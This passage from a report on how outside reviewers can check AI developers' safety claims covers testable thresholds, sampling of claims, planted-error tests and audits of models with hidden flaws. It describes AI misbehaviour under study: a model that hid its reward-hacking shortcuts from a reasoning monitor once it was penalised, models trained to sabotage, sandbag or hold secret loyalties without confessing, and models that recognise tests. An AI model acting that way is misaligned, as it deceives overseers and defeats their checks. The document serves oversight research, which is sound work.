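| Words about shortcuts in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that read only the reasoning would have recorded a drop of more than half in shortcuts, when they had probably become more common. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46.

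By the end, a clean record was also much weaker evidence of an honest solution, even if the reviewer was doing exactly the same check. Suppose the reasoning never mentions a shortcut when the model hasn't taken one. At the start, an honest solution was then about 9 times as likely as a shortcut to produce a record with no mention of one (1 / 0.112). By the end, it was only about 2.7 times as likely (1 / 0.364).

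Google's evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other models. In a similar run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

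Before relying on a record, an outside reviewer therefore has to ask how the developer used it. METR's checklist for Anthropic included a question about this kind of pressure on the model's reasoning, and that was the question Anthropic initially answered wrongly.

If the grading leaves out the model's reasoning, the developer loses an easy way to punish shortcuts that the model openly admits to, and has to detect them from the solution instead. The developer can still read the reasoning to find and fix faults in the tasks, as long as the score doesn't depend on it.

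### Where automated checking helps

Software is most useful to a reviewer when it has something to compare the document with, and when a person decides what a mismatch means. In the biology example and the DeepMind review, it could have taken over much of the tedious work:

| Job | What the software could have found | What a person would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-check the numbers | The method describes 40 tasks and the results cover 36 | Whether the four missing tasks are a slip or hide a bad result |
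| Trace the citations | Two papers cited for an "expert consensus" make a weaker claim | Whether the argument survives with the weaker claim |
| Re-run the tests | The corrected mark is 46%, not 31% | Whether the 50% threshold makes sense |
| List the gaps | No novice took part | Whether the release can go ahead without that evidence |

Cross-checking and listing gaps need only the report, so outside critics can do both without the developer's permission. Tracing citations also requires the cited papers, and a model may misread them, so the software should show the relevant passages next to the claim. Re-running the tests gives the strongest evidence of the four. It requires the raw answers, the scoring program and sometimes the tested model, and a better grader can't make up for a lack of that access.

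False alarms are tolerable when software checks a report for faults. If the software lists 30 possible faults in a long report and 12 are mistakes, a person who spends ten minutes on each needs five hours and wastes two of them. Those two hours are worth spending if one of the other 18 faults would overturn the report's conclusion. Missed faults are a greater danger, because a short list can suggest that the report is sound. The reviewer needs to know how often the software misses a fault, and planting errors in a report can help measure this.

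Nagl similarly concludes that, for law exams, the evidence supports using automated graders to give students feedback, score benchmarks and assist an examiner who reads every script, but not to replace examiners where the mark counts. He recommends repeated runs, comparison with independent human grades and a log of what the grader did. He also notes that no study has tested how well examiners correct a grader that is confident and wrong.

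Reviewers who check an automated grader's work may not do it well, since human markers tend to drift towards a grade they have already seen. A safety reviewer could reduce that risk by reading the report's main argument and writing down a provisional verdict before opening the grader's output. This takes longer than approving a score, and a reviewer with forty reports to finish will be tempted to skip it.

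## Designing frameworks and evaluations that test the truth of claims

A reviewer can do little with a framework that never states what would count as failure. The developer in the biology example had to get experts to assess its new model, and it could meet that requirement whatever the experts found. Most of the remedies are easy to write down but take a lot of work to carry out, and each can become another formality.

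### Requirements that a model can fail

Suppose the framework's wording is "Before any release, experts will assess whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon." A testable version, with invented numbers, might look like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | Novices who use the model complete at most 10 percentage points more of a laboratory exercise, done with harmless materials, than novices who use only the internet |
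| Test | 200 novices, split at random into two equal groups, using the exact version the developer plans to release, with its refusals switched off |
| Refuting result | The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference is above 10 points |
| Decision | Whether to offer the model to the public through a chat window; if the claim fails, the chief executive can approve the release only by publishing the reasons |
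| Expiry | Any further training, any new tool, or four months, whichever comes first |
| Records | The reviewer receives the raw answers, the session logs and the model's version number |

The report in the example would fail straight away, because no novice took part and the experts used an earlier version of the model.

The way a framework defines a refuting result determines whether a poor test helps or hurts the developer. Suppose the measured difference in novices' scores plus the margin of error must not exceed 10 points, and the scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error is about 5.5 points, so the developer passes only if it measures a difference of 4.5 points or less. With 30 in each group, the margin is about 10 points, so the developer passes only if the model gives no measurable help at all. A smaller test is therefore harder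 to pass. If the framework had asked only for "no statistically significant difference", a small test would have been the easiest to pass, because small tests seldom detect a difference.

Recruiting 200 novices costs far more than hiring six biologists for a week, and no developer could afford to do it for every sentence in a report. It makes sense only for the claims that the report's conclusions depend on.

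The developer also has to set the threshold before it sees any scores. Otherwise, it could choose 50% because the model got 46%. Researchers sometimes do this kind of advance planning. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, decided in advance how clearly a model had to show a deliberately planted fault to be used, then worked with seven models chosen by that standard. If a threshold turns out to be a bad one, the developer should be free to change it, provided it publishes the reason and the verdict under both versions.

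A developer could still comply by choosing a threshold that no model would ever cross. One protection is to add a third group of novices who do the exercise with a biologist beside them. If they also score less than 10 points above the internet group, the exercise can't detect help, so the model's pass is not evidence that it gives little help.

The table names a decision because errors do little harm in a document that informs no decision. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers ask developers to describe explicitly which decisions a safety case supports. A developer could satisfy this by naming a decision it has already made, so the record should show when the responsible person read the review and when they made the decision. Requiring an automatic halt after a bad result can pressure evaluators to find good results, as happened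 under Anthropic's former policy. Allowing the chief executive to proceed if they publish their reasons should reduce that pressure, but it also makes the threshold easier to override.

Staufer and colleagues suggest expiry conditions such as substantial retraining, new system components or a new setting for the model. The DeepMind reviewers would add a statement of what observed behaviour would invalidate the argument. A date alone is a weak condition because the developer can put a new date on the old report. Renewal should require at least one new result from the model now in use.

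### Which claims to check in full

Suppose a risk report makes 200 factual claims, 10 of them false, and the reviewer has time to check 20. If the reviewer picks those 20 at random, the chance of including at least one false claim is

P(at least one) = 1 − C(190, 20) / C(200, 20) ≈ 66%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If only one of the 200 claims is false, the chance is 20/200, or 10%. To reach 95%, the reviewer would have to check 51 claims in the first case and 190 in the second.

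A random sample is therefore a reasonable way to find out whether a report is careless throughout, but a poor way to find one fatal mistake. The reviewer can do much better if the report marks the claims its conclusion depends on. If 12 of the 200 claims are marked, the reviewer can check all 12 and use the other eight checks on a random sample of the rest. The reviewer will then always check a false claim among the 12, instead of one time in ten, with the same total of 20 checks. The eight random checks are still useful because without them the developer would have no reason to be careful about the other 188 claims.

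These figures hold only if a check always exposes a false claim. If it does so 80% of the time, as the thorough reviewer did in the earlier count, the 10% falls to 8% and the certainty falls to 80%.

The developer identifies the claims its conclusion depends on by supposing that each claim is false and checking whether the conclusion still holds. A developer that wants an easy review will list only the claims it knows to be solid. The reviewer should therefore draw up a separate list before seeing the developer's, and then ask about every difference.

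### Working from the evidence

Reviewers should also do their own risk analysis before reading the developer's report. The DeepMind reviewers recommend this order partly to avoid adopting the developer's view of what could go wrong. Their analysis included routes to harm that a test of one model might miss, such as a model weakening the company's safety systems and its successor exploiting the damage.

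An experiment with AI reviewers gives some indirect support. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general language models and two commercial reviewing tools. Together the systems found 93 of the errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions, including a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. A reader who starts from a document can check the sentences in it but may not notice what is missing. Someone who had already listed the ways a customer might misuse the model would probably have noticed that the release report left out retraining.

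The reviewer's own analysis takes time and may repeat the developer's work. It also becomes a formality if the reviewer resubmits last year's list. A reviewer who submits the analysis before receiving the developer's report at least cannot copy from it.

Reviewers need the raw records because summaries can omit important evidence. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit. The company trained three models to sabotage its work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations and wrote a report on each model. It nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but for two of the three saboteurs it left the sabotage out of the overall report, and their average scores looked no worse than those of the harmless models. A human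 who read the most suspicious conversations identified all five models correctly within two hours. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a similar problem in a program that reviews scientific papers, which sometimes noted an error in its log but omitted it from the final review.

A developer can defeat the purpose of a review by handing over two million lines of logs in the final week. The reviewer, not the developer, should choose which records to open, and the developer should provide someone who can explain their format.

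Re-running a calculation is an even stronger test of a claim. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 astrophysics and machine learning papers. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79.1% of the numerical errors by reading and 91.1% when it could also run code, though the margins of error overlap. A system that had to fetch the cited papers found 46.7% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. It had no such advantage on the machine learning papers, apparently because the models were already more familiar with that literature.

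Developers have good reasons not to hand their models to every reviewer, but cryptography can let reviewers check some claims without that access. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove that it ran a stated computation without revealing the private data it used. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets a company prove, for instance, that an approved model produced a given output. Such a proof could have exposed the version mismatch in the biology example. However, the researchers tested their system on models far smaller than a frontier language model, and even a perfect proof would show only which computation the developer ran, not whether 40 written tasks are a good test.

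Interviews with the people who ran a test can reveal what nobody wrote down, such as which sessions crashed and which results they threw away. The reviewer should choose interviewees from the session logs, talk to each person separately and ask open questions such as "What would you do differently?" If the company chooses the volunteers and a manager sits in, the interviews will probably match the report and prove little. Staff also need protection from retaliation. Each interview takes an engineer away from other work.

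### Arguing the other side and reporting the gaps

Requiring a counter-case makes somebody look for weaknesses. The DeepMind reviewers think counter-cases could also be a good way to hold a dialogue with the developer. Companies can do some of this themselves. Anthropic published its first sabotage report with an internal review and an outside review by METR (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*).

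A counter-case is easy to fake, because a reviewer who has already decided to approve can write three weak objections and answer each in a sentence. It is harder to fake if a different person writes it and whoever approves the release has to reply in writing to the strongest objection. This takes a second reviewer's time. A good advocate can also make a safe system look dangerous, so the decision-maker has to weigh the counter-case against the case for release rather than just count the objections.

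When the review is over, the reviewer should publish what happened to each load-bearing claim. For the biology example, part of the statement might read:

| Claim | What the reviewer did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The experts tested the release version | Read the session logs | False |
| The model scored 31% | Rescored the raw answers | False; the mark was 46% |
| The safeguards survive retraining by customers | Nothing, because the developer gave no access | Not checked |

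The last row is the most useful to an outsider, who might otherwise assume that the approval covered everything. Current reports seldom give this information. In the survey by Staufer and colleagues, 20 reports averaged 0.35 out of 2 on describing the evaluators' access and resources. The statement should go claim by claim, because a standard paragraph admitting that "no review can be exhaustive" would technically disclose limits without identifying what went unchecked. If developers object that a list of unchecked claims helps attackers, the reviewer could withhold the details but still publish the number of unchecked claims.

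### Planting errors to test the reviewer

To find out how many faults a reviewer misses, somebody has to know where some of the faults are. Software engineers of the 1970s solved this by planting bugs in a program and counting how many the testers found. A regulator could do the same with a copy of a risk report. If a reviewer finds 7 of 10 planted errors and also finds 14 real ones, then

catch rate = 7/10 = 70%

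estimated real errors = 14 / 0.70 = 20

estimated real errors still in the report = 20 − 14 = 6

The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If the reviewer catches only 35% of the real errors, there were 40 of them and 26 remain. Ten planted errors are also too few for a precise estimate. A reviewer who finds 7 of the 10 might have a true catch rate from about 35% to 93%, which would leave between 1 and 26 real errors. Finding 70 out of 100 would narrow that range to between about 4 and 9.

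A second reviewer can replace the planted errors. Suppose one reviewer finds 14 errors and another, working separately, finds 10, of which 7 are also on the first list. The first reviewer found 70% of the second's errors, so the estimated total is again 20 (14 / 0.7). Together they found 17, so about 3 remain. The estimate is too low when both reviewers are good at finding the same kinds of errors, as two people trained at the same laboratory may well be. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many animals live in an area.

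Human reviewers can do badly on such tests. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which a medical journal's reviewers found, on average, between 2.6 and 3 of the nine major errors that researchers had inserted into each paper. At that rate, a reviewer who reported 14 real errors would have missed about 28 or more.

Convincing errors are hard to write. Language models found nearly all the errors in Litvak's first set, so he had to start deleting text as well as changing it. For *Tampered ML*, a 2026 test of whether AI models can spot flawed experiments, reviewers compared the original design with the altered one, chose the sounder one, and then judged whether the planted flaw was fair and consequential. A regulator planting errors in a risk report would need a similar step to keep those that test the right skill, such as a changed version number in a session log, and reject those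 that only test proofreading, such as a misspelt heading.

A reviewer that rejects everything would catch every defect, so the test also needs clean documents. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) tested the checks on its own AI-written code with 65 planted defects and 69 changes without defects. The checks stopped 64 of the defects, but the researchers found that choosing the AI model for the second reviewer involved a trade-off between catching defects and wrongly rejecting clean changes. They also examined why this reviewer rejected 46 of the defects, and in 44 cases the reason was the planted fault.

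Planting errors may make reviewers more careful, as well as measure how careful they are. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked financial drafts that might contain one wrong figure. When the experimenter truthfully told it that only 2% of drafts had an error, it checked nothing in three out of four cases, and it checked more as the rate rose. The experiment covers only one AI model, but airports have the same concern about human screeners. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that because real bombs are so rare in luggage, many airports project stored images of weapons onto the X-rays, and many countries require it. The paper also warns that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective. Reviewers of risk reports might similarly learn to recognise a regulator's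 planted errors by their style.

Planting errors in a report could also lead someone to approve or refuse a release based on the altered version. To prevent this, the regulator has to reveal the errors before the decision and keep the altered copy away from the person making the decision.

### Auditing models with hidden flaws

The same idea works on models. One team trains a model to have a secret fault, and another team tries to find it. Anthropic's exercise with the three saboteur models was one such test, and an easy one, because the company had not trained them to hide what they were doing.

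*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, run by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the auditors did badly. Two of the five models deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors first had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them. They classified only one model correctly, because they flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two underperforming ones. In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They classified two correctly, the same number they would have got right by flagging all five.

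In the second phase, training on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance in the models that had been holding back. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it removes the problem more reliably than it identifies which models have it. A developer could use this training before every dangerous-capability test without first proving that the model was holding back.

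Five models are too few to give a reliable estimate of how often an audit succeeds. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An automated investigator that could only chat with the models included the right behaviour among its ten guesses 35.5% of the time. With the best extra tool, which used another model to generate a wide range of prompts, it succeeded 58.0% of the time.

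With that tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time on models whose behaviour had been planted by training them on documents describing it. The tool helped much less on models trained on examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all when those models had also had the stronger training against confessing. An auditor's score therefore depends heavily on how the models were trained, and nobody knows which kind a naturally deceptive model would resemble. A developer that wanted a flattering score for its auditors could test them on the easier kind.

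A model may also behave well because it can tell that it is in a test. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) compared automated audit conversations with real ones. The audit conversation passed as the more realistic of the two only 4.6% of the time. This rose to 32.8% when the auditor had real instructions, tools and code. A developer that supplies these materials gives up some secrecy.

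Kane and colleagues propose that auditors test for a suspected behaviour by retraining a small part of the model on examples of it and measuring how quickly the model learns. The auditor doesn't have to guess which prompt brings out the behaviour. Models that already had the behaviour learned it faster than models that did not, even when ordinary questioning could not distinguish them. The auditor still has to suspect the right behaviour and have permission to retrain the model, and the researchers have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

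### Assignment, back-checks and penalties

Reviewers who can find faults also need an incentive to look for them. An AI regulator could copy the random assignment, central payment, back-checks and accuracy bonus that worked in Gujarat. It should limit the back-checks to questions with a definite answer, such as which version the experts used and what score the raw answers get.

Repeating some reviews could greatly change the reviewer's incentives. In the earlier example, a thorough review cost $90,000 more than a shallow one, and a 2% chance of a $1 million penalty did not justify the extra cost. Suppose a second team repeats a random 20% of reviews and exposes half of the shallow ones it repeats. A shallow reviewer's chance of blame rises to 1 − (0.98 × 0.90), or 11.8%, and the expected penalty rises to $118,000, so a thorough review becomes cheaper. If each repeat costs $60,000, the scheme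 adds an average of $12,000 per review.

Random assignment becomes a formality when the pool of reviewers is very small, and so do back-checks when reviewers know the date in advance. Penalties for false statements work best when a framework specifies what developers must claim, so that they can't avoid risk by saying less. Penalties should also be much lower for developers that find and correct their own mistakes, or the threat of a penalty will discourage them from looking for any.

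### Rules, principles and who applies them

A regulator can write a rule, such as "keep the raw answers for five years", or a principle, such as "show that the remaining risk is acceptable". Rules are predictable, and an official with little technical knowledge can enforce them. But they also encourage developers to do only what the text requires, and a rule that names a specific test will soon be out of date. New York City had a specific rule about yearly bias audits, but its officials still missed most of the problems the state's reviewers reported.

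Principles cover situations nobody foresaw, but a developer can argue that almost any conduct satisfies them, so the regulator needs staff who can rebut such arguments. OpenAI's dispute with its critics over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how a loosely worded commitment can leave outsiders with nothing to enforce.

A framework can combine a principle with rules. The principle should require developers to show that a model is safe enough but leave them free to choose how. Rules should govern the evidence, because developers don't need flexibility about whether to record the model's version, set the threshold before the test or let the reviewer see the raw answers. An overstretched regulator may enforce the rules about records, which is easy, and never check whether the developer has shown that the model is safe enough.

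In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine audit regimes, including those for aircraft and nuclear cybersecurity. They concluded that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of people to audit AI, though they call their staffing figures rough. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that require inside access to a model. Private auditors under public oversight could handle company governance, security and tests from the outside. Their cases describe who does what in each industry but don't measure how well it works.

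A company can also set up an internal audit function, whose staff check the company's controls and report to the board, not to the managers they audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model, of the systems around it (such as monitoring and access controls) and of governance. Audits of the model are the most direct but go out of date fastest. Governance audits are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but they can miss a great deal. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit company Equifax had documented risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but had not fixed known vulnerabilities that attackers then used.

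Internal auditors can read logs that the company would never send outside, and can follow up a problem for months, but outsiders may reasonably doubt that a company can audit itself impartially. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists, and would require a gap before employees audit controls they helped to design. Companies that sign the European code of practice are already expected to make someone responsible for assessing their risk processes and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. A company could do this with an annual audit in which the auditors read only policies, so the board should ask its auditors which controls they tried to defeat.

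### The objection from speed and scarcity

Thorough reviews may be too slow for companies that release a major model roughly every 110 days, the figure Gomez and colleagues cite. One round of the DeepMind review took four person-months and covered a single argument. If a review takes longer than the model stays current, its findings will apply to a product that people have stopped using. Competitors who skip the review will also get to market first.

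Reviewing every frontier release would take relatively few people. If each of the twelve companies that had published frameworks by the end of 2025 released a model every 110 days, they would release about 40 a year. At four person-months each, the reviews would take 160 person-months, or about 13 people working full time. If each release needed reviews of four separate arguments, with two rounds apiece, they would take about 107 people. The industry could afford this, but the reviewers would have to understand frontier models, be willing to leave better-paid jobs and have no stake in the result. Few people qualify, and training more takes years.

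Under tiered review, a release with new abilities or a new kind of customer gets a full review, while a small update gets a check that the old evidence still applies. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that give limited assurance within six to eight weeks, which fits inside a 110-day cycle. Developers would have a reason to call every release a small update, as the dispute over Google's Deep Think suggests. To counter this, the regulator could fully review a random share of the releases that developers call small updates.

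Continuous access saves calendar time because most questions don't depend on the final model. An embedded assessor can examine the threshold, the tasks and the scoring program weeks before training ends, and then only needs to re-run the tests on the release version. The drawback is that assessors and developers grow familiar with each other when they share an office for months.

Software can do a first pass cheaply. The best model in Litvak's test found 71 of the 100 planted errors at about 30 cents a paper, and the general-purpose models together found 91, so using several models is an inexpensive improvement. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports a similar gain in hidden-flaw audits, where one automated investigator solved a test 13% of the time and pooling the findings of many raised that to 42%. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, but Zubeldia and colleagues found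 rates below 10% for most of their systems. Automating the first pass would give people more time for omissions, interviews and weak reasoning, unless a manager sees a clean automated report and cancels the human review.

These measures shorten the review but can't guarantee that it will finish on time. If it doesn't, the company can delay the release, limit it to uses for which the evidence is complete, or release on schedule and publish a list of the unchecked claims on which its case depends. A company with a strong commercial reason to choose the third option would at least have to do so openly, and its customers and regulator could decide whether to wait for the review to finish.
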